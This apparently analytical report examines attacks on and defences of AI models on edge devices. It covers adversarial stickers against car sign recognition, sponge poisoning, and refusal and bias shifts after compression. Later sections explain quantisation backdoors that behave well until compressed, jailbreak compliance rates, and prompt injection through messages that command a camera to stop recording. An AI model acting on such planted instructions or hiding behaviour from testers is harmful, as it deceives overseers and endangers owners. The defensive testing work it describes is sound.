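### What happened with commercial cars

Traffic signs allow the best comparison between laboratory tests and tests of finished products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. But it tested only one system, so it could not show how common the weakness was.

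*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four popular cars from 2023 and 2024 against three published attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, which use stickers to hide a sign from recognition systems. The researchers prepared each attack on two public models because the cars' own models were secret. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs, which made five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two models, this gave 30 combinations. The researchers drove towards each altered sign three times.

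Only two combinations worked. Both hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs, although that car still recognised altered speed-limit signs. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with the average of 51.6 per cent that the original papers reported for attacks transferred between models.

| Attack | Success against other models in the original paper | Average over 0–30 metres with known weights | Calculated success over the whole approach | Successful combinations on cars |
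|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 19% | 57% | 7% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46% | 87% | 45% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 90% | 48% | 5% | 0 of 10 |

None of the three attacks had public code, so the team rebuilt them. In the original papers' set-ups, the rebuilt versions succeeded in 61, 85 and 99 per cent of cases, close to or above the published figures. Faulty reconstruction is therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

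The choice of distances explains part of the difference. FTE's success rate fell from 99 per cent in its original set-up to 48 per cent when Wang and colleagues averaged it over the full approach from 30 metres. FTE worked well at close range but hid the sign only 3 per cent of the time at 15 to 20 metres.

Another reason is that a car does more than classify single pictures. The researchers showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed throughout the approach, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once. If the approach consists of *m* periods, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and an attack succeeds in period *i* with probability *fᵢ*, the chances of success are

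*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ for hiding a sign, and

1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*ₘ) for making one appear.

An attacker with a 0.5 probability of success in each of five periods hides a sign 3 per cent of the time but makes a false one appear 97 per cent of the time. The team tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the low success rate of those attacks is little evidence that the cars would resist false signs.

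The formulas treat the periods as independent. But a sticker that fools a model at 20 metres is more likely to fool it at 18, so the true chance of hiding a sign is probably higher than the formulas give, and the true chance of making one appear is probably lower. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, while the car that missed the altered stop signs had memory.

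The slow test speed probably favoured the cars. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph, so the last 30 metres took about 13 seconds. At 30 mph, that distance takes just over two seconds. If an attack has a 0.9 probability of hiding the sign in each second, the formula gives a success rate of 24 per cent at the lower speed and 79 per cent at the higher one. The team also ran all the tests on sunny afternoons.

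Three runs per combination are few. Wang and colleagues write that they cannot calculate statistical significance for a single combination because its three results were identical, but an exact confidence limit does not require variation. After three failures, the upper limit on an attack's success rate is 63 per cent, because an attack that works that often would still fail all three runs 5 per cent of the time. The 28 failures together are good evidence that these attacks do not work on most cars, but they do not prove that any particular car is safe. The team also estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of such systems sold in the United States in 2023, a figure that includes every car sold by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four of them.

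The home camera can benefit from the same asymmetry between hiding and appearing. If it analyses 20 pictures a second and a burglar is in view for four seconds, he has to stay hidden in all 80 pictures. However, an alert after every single detection would cause too many false alarms, about 170 a day if the camera makes an error in one of every 10,000 pictures. If the camera instead requires three detections within four seconds, it would detect a burglar whose jacket hides him in 95 per cent of pictures about 77 per cent of the time, assuming independent errors. This rule would prevent most random false alarms, but not those caused by a coat on a hook that looks like a person in every picture.

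### Does compression make a model more fragile?

Compression changes the model, so a robustness test on the original may not apply to the version on the device. Shafique and colleagues report that pruning, which removes weights, can reduce the memory the weights need by a factor of about 4 when it removes whole blocks and up to 190 when it removes individual weights. They also describe a quantised model that needed less memory by a factor of 6.2 and lost only 0.15 per cent of its accuracy. But a compressed model can become easier to fool even if it stays accurate on ordinary pictures.

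Rounding can erase an attack or amplify it. Suppose a device rounds the values passed between layers to the nearest tenth. If an attack raises a value from 0.32 to 0.33, both round to 0.3 and the change disappears. If it raises a value from 0.349 to 0.351, the rounded value goes from 0.3 to 0.4, a change fifty times as large as the original.

Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found in *Defensive Quantization* that models quantised with the usual methods were more vulnerable than the originals because the errors caused by manipulated inputs grew from layer to layer. When they added a training rule that limits this growth, their quantised models became more robust than the originals.

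In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, by contrast, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) found that models with one-bit weights and values resisted some attacks better than full-precision models and did no worse against others. They warned that part of such an advantage can be an illusion, because rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, which can defeat an attack program without making the model harder to fool. Bernhard, Moëllic and Dutertre (2019) studied quantised models for embedded devices and concluded that, for this reason, quantisation gave no reliable protection. They also found that attacks transferred poorly between models with different precision, but this gives the example fleet little protection because a burglar can buy a camera with the same quantised model.

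The evidence on pruning is also mixed. If pruning removes half of the weights in the linear example and leaves the others unchanged, the attacker can shift the score by only 0.5. But developers usually retrain a pruned model, and the remaining weights may grow. In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018), Guo, Zhang and colleagues found that moderate pruning made models more robust but excessive pruning made them less robust. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (2019), Ye, Xu and colleagues got better results by pruning a large model while hardening it against attacks than by training a small model to be robust from the start.

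The results depend on the method and degree of compression, so the manufacturer should test the exact file it will ship, on the chip that will run it. This also guards against a dishonest supplier, who could train a model to behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after quantisation, as *Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2021) showed.

### Wasting energy and time

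Some attacks leave a model's answers correct but increase the energy needed to compute them. Many AI accelerators save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and in a typical image model a large share of the values passed between layers are zero. A sponge example is an input designed to produce as few zeros as possible, so the chip skips fewer multiplications and uses more energy.

Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, moved the attack into training, so that every ordinary input becomes expensive. The attacker needs to control only a few model updates, for example as a participant in federated learning. On the examples under the attacker's control, training minimises

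*L* − *λE*, with *E* = Σ *φ*² / (*φ*² + *σ*),

where *L* is the usual error, *φ* is a value passed between layers, and *λ* sets the strength of the attack. With a *σ* of one millionth, a value of 0 adds nothing to *E*, while a value of 0.01 adds 0.99. Training therefore replaces zeros with tiny numbers that hardly affect the answer but that the chip cannot skip. Cinà and colleagues report that the attack can cancel almost all the benefit of an accelerator, and that repairing the model may cost too much for most users.

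The effect was much smaller on phones. In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran clean and poisoned image models on phones with one of two Qualcomm chips, either the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 or the older Snapdragon 845. Each run started with a full battery and went through a test set 100 times.

| Model and chip | Battery used by the clean model | Battery used by poisoned models |
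|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, 8 Gen 1 | 16% | 17–21% |
| MobileNetV3, 845 | 16% | 18–19% |
| MobileNetV2, 8 Gen 1 | 16% | 20% |
| MobileNetV2, 845 | 14% | 16% |

These measurements explain why Tsiatsikas and colleagues give two different figures for the attack. The range of 14 to 21 per cent is the battery used in a whole run, and it includes runs of the clean models. The "25% battery drain" is probably the relative increase from 16 to 20 per cent. The original text also gives 20 per cent extra consumption for the newer chip, which seems to come from dividing the same 4 points by 20 instead of 16. The attack itself used an extra 1 to 5 percentage points of the battery, an increase of 6 to 31 per cent.

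Even this increase is uncertain, because the researchers' second measurement, based on voltage, current and running time, hardly shows it. After the first ten passes, the clean MobileNetV3 on the newer chip drew about 6.3 watts for 2,229 seconds, or 14.1 kilojoules. The most strongly poisoned version drew 7.1 watts but finished in 2,033 seconds, so it used 14.4 kilojoules, or 2 per cent more. For MobileNetV2 on the same chip, the poisoned model used slightly less energy than the clean one by the same calculation. Neither method is precise, because the battery gauge shows only whole percentages and the power readings come from software. The study is a reason to measure energy use before release, but it does not establish that sponge poisoning drains or slows phones substantially.

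The evidence for delay attacks is stronger on devices that adjust their effort to the input. Some models stop early on easy pictures and use all their layers only for hard ones. In *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth* (2020), Hong, Kaya and colleagues altered pictures so that such models almost never stopped early. This removed 90 to 100 per cent of the savings from stopping early and made answers 1.5 to 5 times slower in a typical setup of small devices and a server. Language models have a similar weakness, since an input can provoke a long answer and every additional token takes time and energy.

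Time limits are a simple way to contain the damage. If the camera's language model produces ten tokens a second, a limit of 60 tokens stops any description after six seconds. The vision model should have priority over the language model, so that a flood of commands cannot delay burglar alerts. A time limit does not help much against sponge poisoning, which makes every inference use slightly more energy. To detect such poisoning, the manufacturer can compare each new model's energy use and share of zero activations with those of the previous version on the same pictures.

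### Defences and their costs

The best measurements of defences come from general research on image models. Adversarial training is the best-tested method. Madry and colleagues write its goal as

min over *w* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* of *L*(*w*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

For each training picture *x*, the inner part usually uses the iterated attack to search for the change *δ* that causes the largest error. The outer part adjusts the weights *w* to reduce that error.

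This training raised their large classifier's accuracy on attacked pictures from 3.5 to 45.8 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. A model a tenth as wide reached 43.7 per cent under attack, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell further, from 92.7 to 79.4 per cent. Edge devices need small models, so the larger loss applies to them. These losses suggest that adversarial training does not make models generalise better, contrary to what Wingarz and colleagues write. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) later reached about 74 per cent under attack on the same pictures, but with very large models and a great deal of training.

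Adversarial training adds computation only during development, since a hardened model runs as fast on the camera as an ordinary one of the same size. With seven attack steps per picture, as in the 2017 experiment, training takes about eight times as much computation. The resulting protection covers mainly the kind of change used in training. A model hardened against faint changes may still miss a person with a bold patch, so the manufacturer should include patches in the training.

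A certified defence guarantees that no attack within a stated limit can change certain answers. *PatchCleanser*, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), runs the model on copies of a picture, each with a mask over a different part. The mask positions overlap so that at least one mask covers the whole of an attacker's patch, wherever it is. If the answers disagree, the system adds a second mask to the copies with minority answers. An answer obtained with the patch covered should stay the same under any second mask, while an answer caused by the patch changes once a second mask covers the patch. If the model labels a clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the system's answer for that picture.

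On a standard test with 1,000 categories, *PatchCleanser* classified 83.9 per cent of clean pictures correctly and could guarantee the right answer on 62.1 per cent against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the image. The guarantee requires running the model many times, so with 36 mask positions the example camera would need at least 1.8 seconds per picture instead of 0.05. The camera could run the check only when something moves but the vision model finds nobody. But 2 per cent of a 640-by-480 picture is a square only 78 pixels wide, and a jacket close to the door would cover much more. The figures are also for classifying whole pictures, and finding people within a scene needs an adapted method.

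Input checks are meant to remove or recognise manipulated inputs, for example by smoothing the picture, compressing it or comparing it with normal data. Kurshan and colleagues also propose running a second "shadow" model and looking for disagreements between the two. These checks can take little computation, but many fail once the attacker takes them into account. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine recent defences, several of which altered the input. Seven relied on making the gradient hard to calculate, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. A shadow model may also share the first model's weakness, since attacks transfer between models.

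Using several sensors makes an attack harder if they measure different things. A patterned jacket does not hide body heat, so a simple infrared motion sensor could still detect a burglar whom the vision model misses. It would also react to dogs, so the camera would have to filter the alarms. A single object can still fool different kinds of sensor. In *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues designed the shapes of 3D-printed objects to hide them from both sensors. The attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against open-source driving software.

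| Defence | Measured protection | Lost accuracy | Cost on a small device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | From 3.5 to 45.8% right under attack (large model) | 8 points for the large model, 13 for the small one | None when running; about eight times the training |
| *PatchCleanser* | 62.1% guaranteed against a patch of 2% of the picture | Small on clean pictures | At least 36 runs per picture |
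| Input checks | Often little once the attacker knows them | Depends on the check | Usually low; a second model can double the work |
| Several sensors | No general figure; a joint attack succeeded in over 90% of cases | Possibly more false alarms | Extra hardware and power |
| Time limits | A fixed maximum delay per request | Cuts off some long answers | Almost none |

The three-detection rule, a motion sensor and time limits seem the best value for the example camera. Adversarial training is worth trying if the hardened model still recognises people reliably in ordinary pictures, because lower accuracy would cause misses in every home, not only in those targeted by a burglar who has prepared a patterned jacket.

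### Testing against someone who knows the defence

Test results are misleading if a defence stops only the attacks its designers tried. Madry and colleagues also trained their large classifier on one-step attacks alone. It then classified 95.1 per cent of pictures correctly under the one-step attack and none under the iterated attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 published defences they examined, although most of the designers had tried to test against attackers who knew the defence.

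The manufacturer should therefore give its testers the weights, the input checks, the alert rule and a camera to experiment with. A reasonable test then has five steps:

1. State what the attacker may change, such as every pixel by a few brightness levels or an area the size of a jacket.
2. Attack the whole chain from the sensor to the alert, including the quantised model and any input checks.
3. If a component blocks the gradient, replace it with a smooth approximation while searching for the attack, then test the result on the real component.
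4. Compare this with transfer and query attacks, using several starting points and enough steps that further steps no longer help.
5. Print the best patterns and film them at different distances, angles and times of day, including at night in infrared.

Athalye and colleagues list ways to spot a faulty test. An attacker who has the model's weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, and an iterated attack should do at least as well as a single-step attack. If the attacker may change every pixel without limit, the attack should always succeed. A result that breaks one of these rules usually means that the attack program has failed, not that the model is robust.

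The testers should also report the number of trials, because even after 100 walks past the camera with no successful attack, the true success rate could still be about 3 per cent. They should test separately whether someone can influence the camera's language model by holding up written instructions.

### Rare events and the energy budget

Wingarz and colleagues call for models that withstand both attackers and "black swans", which are rare, hard-to-predict events with serious consequences. The two problems need different tests. A tester can imitate an attacker by searching for the worst input within some limit, but nobody can list all the unusual situations a camera might record, such as a person crawling through smoke or a spider's web that glows in infrared light. Training a model on small pixel changes gives no particular reason to expect it to answer correctly in those situations.

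Ordinary test sets are also too small to measure rare failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a camera misses fewer than one person in 1,000, the manufacturer needs about 3,000 test visits without a miss, and the visits have to resemble those in real homes. It can also stage scenes to test for dangers it anticipates. For dangers it doesn't anticipate, the camera can fall back on motion alerts when the model's scores are unusually uncertain. However, a model can give a wrong answer a high score, so a machine that could injure someone also needs a mechanical limit.

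Several of these defences conflict with energy efficiency, another challenge Wingarz and colleagues identify. Running the vision model 36 times uses roughly 36 times the energy, and a second model uses power all day even if no attack comes. Wingarz and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest model that does a task well enough. An attacker can also increase energy use by making every input look difficult, as in the slowdown attack on models that stop early. The camera could set a daily energy allowance for the expensive checks and fall back on motion alerts when the allowance runs out. An attacker who used up the allowance would then cause more false alarms but could not turn off the alerts.

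## Checking a small language model for harmful behaviour

The example camera's language model can cause harm even when nobody has tampered with it, for instance by giving its owner fluent, confident but dangerous advice. Accuracy tests do not cover such answers. As with robustness, results for the supplier's original model may not apply to the compressed copy.

### What runs on phones and small computers

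In late 2026, the language models on phones typically use a few billion weights at a time. Apple's larger on-device model keeps 20 billion weights in flash storage but activates only 1 to 4 billion for each request. Google's Gemma 4 E2B and E4B use about 2 and 4 billion, and both can run offline on machines such as the Raspberry Pi (Kundu, *Google's Gemma 4 AI can run on smartphones, no Internet required*). Google based Gemini Nano 4, its model for Android phones, on these two models. Nano 4 first arrived on four Google phones and three Samsung phones (Li, *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*, 2026). Google also released a Gemma 4 with 12 billion weights for laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory (ケータイ Watch, *グーグル「Gemma 4 12B」発表、メモリー16GBで動作するAIモデル*, 2026).

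Different model files can share the same name. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone* gives the size of Gemma 4 E2B as about 1.3 gigabytes, while Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) gives 4.2 gigabytes. The sizes probably differ because the files are compressed to different levels. A safety result for "Gemma 4 E2B" therefore may not apply to the copy on a particular phone.

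### Six kinds of harm

Wingarz and colleagues adopt six categories that Röttger and colleagues used to sort published safety tests for language models.

| Category | What the model does | Example on a device |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Stereotypes or leaves out groups of people | A camera calls one visitor "a neighbour" and another "a suspicious man" because of his skin colour |
| Toxicity | Insults, mocks or threatens | A phone suggests an abusive reply to a message |
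| Harmful advice | Gives dangerous instructions | A kitchen speaker recommends mixing two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas |
| Hazardous behaviour | Flatters the user instead of being accurate, or seeks power | A watch agrees with its wearer that his chest pain is nothing serious |
| Misuse | Helps someone who intends harm | A laptop model writes fraudulent messages without a connection |
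| Value misalignment | Treats the values of some groups as everyone's | A family assistant presents one culture's view of caring for elderly parents as the normal one |

The user may be the victim in most of these categories but is the attacker in cases of misuse. This affects the choice of protection, because an owner who wants dangerous instructions has a strong reason to switch off a safeguard that other owners would keep.

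Test results also depend on definitions. Wingarz and colleagues note that one popular tool counts rude or unreasonable comments as toxic, while another lists mockery and dismissive statements, so the two could give the same model different scores. Sycophancy, the habit of echoing the user's opinion, is more common in larger models, so a test for it may find less in a small model on a device than in a cloud assistant.

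### How safety training works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in vast amounts of text, some of it hateful or dangerous. Safety training then teaches the model which answers to avoid. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. For a request to build a bomb, they prefer a refusal. The training program then adjusts the language model to raise the average value of

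*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y* | *x*)],

where *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's answer and *r* is the predicted preference. The probabilities of that answer after and before this training are *p* and *p*₀, and *β* sets the penalty for moving away from the earlier model.

The penalty keeps the model fluent, but it also preserves much of the earlier model. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites evidence that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. Suppose a model gives the opening "I can't" a probability of 0.52 and "Sure" 0.48. A device that always picks the likelier opening will refuse. If rounding the weights shifts 0.03 of probability from "I can't" to "Sure", the device will start with "Sure" and probably continue with the harmful answer.

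### Refusals after compression

Early results were fairly reassuring. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong, Duan and colleagues tested three language models with five compression methods. The 4-bit versions were about as trustworthy as the originals and sometimes did better on ethics and fairness, but the 3-bit and pruned versions did worse. *Silent Alarm* (2026) still cites the favourable 4-bit result but adds that quantisation usually makes models less safe.

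Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for compressed copies that a developer might approve by mistake. He compressed six models of up to about 7 billion weights in several formats, including GGUF, a family of file formats common on personal computers, and AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample text to decide how to round the weights. He called a copy a hidden danger if the quality score of its answers fell by at most 2 points but its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points.

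| Format | Copies tested | Hidden dangers |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 0 |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 6 | 0 |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 6 | 1 |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 6 | 1, and 1 borderline |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 |

In the worst case, a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights had a refusal rate for harmful requests 68 points lower than the original model's, although its main quality score was 8 points higher. A developer who checked only quality would have considered the copy an improvement. The 4-bit GGUF copies did far better, but Kadadekar still rejected one of the six after further checks.

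Kaya found that compression can also make a model refuse more requests. He gave 400 jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around refusals, to three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and to their compressed copies. Llama 3.2 complied with 45.0 per cent of them at full precision and 34.8 per cent at 4 bits. Its refusal rate for harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen2.5 became more likely to produce harmful content in another test, which supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. Its 4-bit copy continued into harmful content in 24.2 per cent of cases, up from 18.0 per cent. Qwen3 showed no significant change in either test, and neither did any 8-bit copy after correction for the number of comparisons.

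The two studies seem to disagree about GPTQ copies of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights. Kadadekar's copy refused harmful requests 21 percentage points less often, while Kaya's complied with jailbreaks 5 points less often. The prompts differed, but Kaya's main experiment suggests another reason. He shuffled the rounding errors in the default 4-bit copies among neighbouring weights, or replaced them with random noise of the same size. Some of the altered models became more compliant and others less, and the average change was near zero. The direction of the original shift therefore depended on the pattern of rounding errors, which differs between copies even at the same number of bits.

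He also built a copy of Llama 3.2 with errors half as large. Its score on the usual check, how well a model predicts ordinary text, hardly changed, but the share of jailbreaks it complied with was 5.8 points lower. Both studies agree that a general measure of quality cannot replace a safety test, but the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain because each study is a preprint by a single researcher who relied mainly on other language models to judge the answers.

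The manufacturer may also compress the key-value cache, the model's working memory for a conversation. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this on 320 harmful prompts and reports that most models had refusal rates close to the originals with a 4-bit cache, while a 2-bit cache reduced Gemma 2's rate from 73 to 13 per cent. A model can also start refusing different prompts while its overall rate barely changes. DeepSeek-7B refused 166 prompts originally and 159 with a 4-bit cache, but it answered about 22 of the prompts it had refused before and refused about 15 that it had previously answered.

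The choice of model may affect safety more than the number of bits does. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that five models refused between 10 and 75 per cent of unethical medical requests at 16 bits, and that this difference between models was larger than any change caused by compression. The manufacturer should therefore compare the candidates' safety before deciding how to compress one.

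### Measuring bias in compressed copies

A common bias test asks a model a question without giving it enough information to answer. For example, the test might describe an old man and a young man at a shop and ask which of them could not use his phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the description, and a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype.

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 10 models with 50 compressed copies on 13 datasets. Average bias scores often stayed the same while many individual answers changed. In one set of conversations, 21 per cent of answers switched between biased and unbiased. Answers the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. The 4-bit copies changed 4 to 6 times as much as the 8-bit ones.

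Switched answers alone do not show that a model has become more harmful. In Kaya's study, 8-bit copies switched the label on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts without a significant change in the overall rate. Unequal effects across groups are more worrying. Hua and colleagues found that bias worsened by up to 18.6 per cent for some groups and improved by up to 14.1 per cent for others. These are the extremes of many comparisons, and only 11.4 per cent of the changes in bias scores were significant after correction. The automatic judge was also imprecise on two of the four datasets with free-text answers. Still, the manufacturer should report bias for each group, because an average can hide the fact that a copy treats older visitors worse and younger ones better.

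In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) gave three models 12,148 questions with missing information, before and after pruning. The table shows how often the models chose the stereotyped answer when the pruning method took typical inputs into account. Random guessing among the three possible answers would pick the stereotyped one 33.3 per cent of the time.

| Model | Original | Half of weights removed | 70% removed |
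|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5, 3.8 billion | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |

Mistral's result is the most worrying. With half its weights removed, it chose stereotyped answers far more often than chance would explain, while the standard measure of its errors on ordinary text rose by only 3.5 per cent. Gemma and Phi were almost unaffected at that level. With 70 per cent of its weights removed, Gemma chose stereotyped answers at a high rate, but this was close to the rate expected from random guessing, and its errors on ordinary text had also risen sharply. This suggests that the model had mostly lost the ability to interpret the questions.

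Rath and Maliakkal go too far in concluding that pruning is a categorically greater risk than quantisation, because they compare the most severe pruning with published results on ordinary quantisation. But their tests on Apple hardware give the manufacturer another reason to avoid pruning that sets individual weights to zero. It saved neither storage nor time, because the software still stored and multiplied the zeros.

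### Fine-tuning and hidden behaviour

Fine-tuning a model can weaken its refusals even when the training examples are harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful prompts it answered harmfully rose from 0.3 to about 16 per cent, probably because nearly all the examples show the model doing what someone asked. Camera owners who fine-tune their models to write descriptions in a particular style could weaken refusals in a similar way.

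Compression can also restore information that a developer has tried to remove from a model. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites an experiment in which up to 83 per cent of such information returned after quantisation. The training meant to remove it had apparently changed the weights so slightly that rounding them undid much of the change.

A dishonest supplier can exploit rounding. If a device rounds weights to the nearest tenth, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different full-precision models therefore produce the same compressed copy, so the supplier can publish a model that behaves well until it is compressed. Egashira, Vero and colleagues demonstrated this for language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). Their compressed models wrote insecure code, inserted content chosen by the attacker or refused harmless requests.

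Egashira and colleagues extended the attack to GGUF formats in 2025. The good results of 4-bit GGUF in ordinary tests therefore do not protect against a malicious supplier. Even a test of the compressed copy can miss misbehaviour limited to a topic the testers did not consider.

### When a message becomes a command

A language model receives its instructions and the text it has to read as one sequence of tokens. If the camera manufacturer added a feature that summarises messages from couriers, the model would receive the manufacturer's instructions, the owner's request and then the message. If the message contained an instruction to stop recording, the model might follow it as though the owner had written it. This attack is called prompt injection, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security names it as a threat to small language models on devices. A web page, a calendar entry or a sign held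 up to the camera could carry the same kind of text.

If the model can only write text, the owner gets a false summary, but the damage can be much greater if other software acts on its output. *Google unveils Gemma 4 open models that can run on smartphones, PC* (Shrivastava) describes built-in function calling, in which the model writes a structured request for another program to carry out. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that Gemma 4 lets Google's Pixel 10 control smart-home equipment offline and carry out hands-free commands.

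Safety training gives limited protection because "stop recording" is an acceptable command when it comes from the owner. The model has to identify who wrote the text as well as what it means. Running the model offline does not prevent the attack, because the attack arrives in a message that the owner wants to read. Running offline also removes one protection, since no provider can watch for the same suspicious wording across thousands of users.

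Filters that look for commands in messages can stop some attempts. But if a filter and the model together block 99 per cent of attempts, an attacker who sends 200 independently worded messages has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker may need to send only one message if they have practised on their own camera first.

Limits outside the model are more reliable. While the camera summarises a message, its software can refuse every function call, whatever the model writes. The Canadian Centre also recommends giving AI agents only the access they need and deciding which actions require human approval. These limits make the camera less convenient, since an owner who says "read Anna's message and set the alarm for the time she suggests" would have to confirm the alarm. People who see many confirmation requests may also approve them without reading.

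### A test procedure

Since neither the number of bits nor the quality of the answers predicts safety, the manufacturer should test each build directly:

1. Save the exact compressed file with its inference engine, fixed instructions, cache format and settings for choosing tokens, and test them together.
2. Write prompts for all six categories in every language the camera supports. Add messages with embedded commands, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program.
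3. Give the same prompts to the original model and the compressed one. Include an 8-bit copy to see how many answers change even with mild compression.
4. Have people read every pair of answers that an automatic judge labels differently, and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which model wrote which answer.
5. Compare the results with limits set in advance, for harmful answers and for unnecessary refusals.
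6. Repeat the test after every retraining, new compression or change to the inference engine.

Using the same prompts for both models makes small changes easier to detect. In Kaya's jailbreak test, the original Llama alone complied with 54 of the 400 prompts, and the compressed copy alone complied with 13. The compressed copy's compliance rate was therefore lower by (54 − 13) / 400, or about 10 percentage points. If compression had no net effect, either model would be equally likely to be the one that complied with each of these 67 prompts, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in two million tests.

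### What 500 harmless answers prove

Suppose the compressed model answers 500 representative prompts without a single harmful reply. If the true rate of harmful replies is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with it at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 per cent.

If each of the 10,000 cameras answers 20 requests a day, the fleet gives 200,000 replies a day, and a rate of 0.6 per cent would make about 1,200 of them harmful. The real number may be zero, but the test cannot rule out 1,200. To show with the same confidence that the fleet averages no more than one harmful reply a day, the manufacturer would need about 600,000 test prompts without a failure.

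The limit also holds only if the judge recognises every harmful answer. In part of Kaya's study, the automatic judge marked 21.1 per cent of replies as harmful and human labellers marked 38.3 per cent, mostly because the two treated unfinished replies differently. If the judge recognised only 55 per cent of harmful answers, the limit would rise to about 1.1 per cent, or some 2,200 replies a day.

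Representative prompts are hard to collect when private requests stay on the devices. The manufacturer could ask volunteers to share theirs, although people may ask different questions when they know someone will read them. A separate test with jailbreaks can measure how easily someone can misuse the model, but its results do not show how often an ordinary household will get a harmful answer.

### Local filters

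A filter checks the user's request, the model's answer or both. It can catch harmful answers that safety training fails to prevent, and the manufacturer can update it without retraining the language model. Apple uses separate guardrail models for different languages and has native speakers try to provoke harmful answers.

When most answers are harmless, even a filter with a low error rate can block more harmless answers than harmful ones. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is harmful and that a filter catches 90 per cent of harmful answers but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 200,000 answers a day, the filter would stop 180 harmful ones, miss 20 and block almost 2,000 harmless ones. MacStories' *Foundation Models, Apps, and Shortcuts* reports a real example of overblocking, in which Apple's on-device model in iOS 26 frequently refused to respond when a request contained the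 name of an Apple product.

Memory is another constraint. Llama Guard 3, the filter model that Hua and colleagues used as a judge, has 8 billion weights. At 4 bits each, these take 4 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the camera's language model. A smaller classifier would fit but might miss more, and compressing it could also change its decisions. The camera also has to hold back each answer until the check is complete, or risk showing the beginning of a harmful one.

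Wingarz and colleagues point out that nobody can ensure that filters keep running on hardware outside the provider's control. Local filters are therefore mainly useful to people who want them, such as a parent whose child talks to the camera.

### Repairing or strengthening safety training

If a compressed copy fails the test, the simplest repair is to compress the original differently and test again. Storing the camera's language model at 8 bits would take 3 gigabytes instead of 1.5. If there is no room for that, *Q-resafe* (2025) proposes repairing the compressed model's safety. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* argues that this method requires additional selected data and works only with some kinds of quantisation. It proposes preserving safe behaviour during quantisation instead, and *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) similarly takes bias into account during pruning.

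*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a phone model whose training accounted for rounding its weights to 2 bits. Kaya's and Kadadekar's results concern models compressed after training, so they do not show whether rounding made Apple's model less safe.

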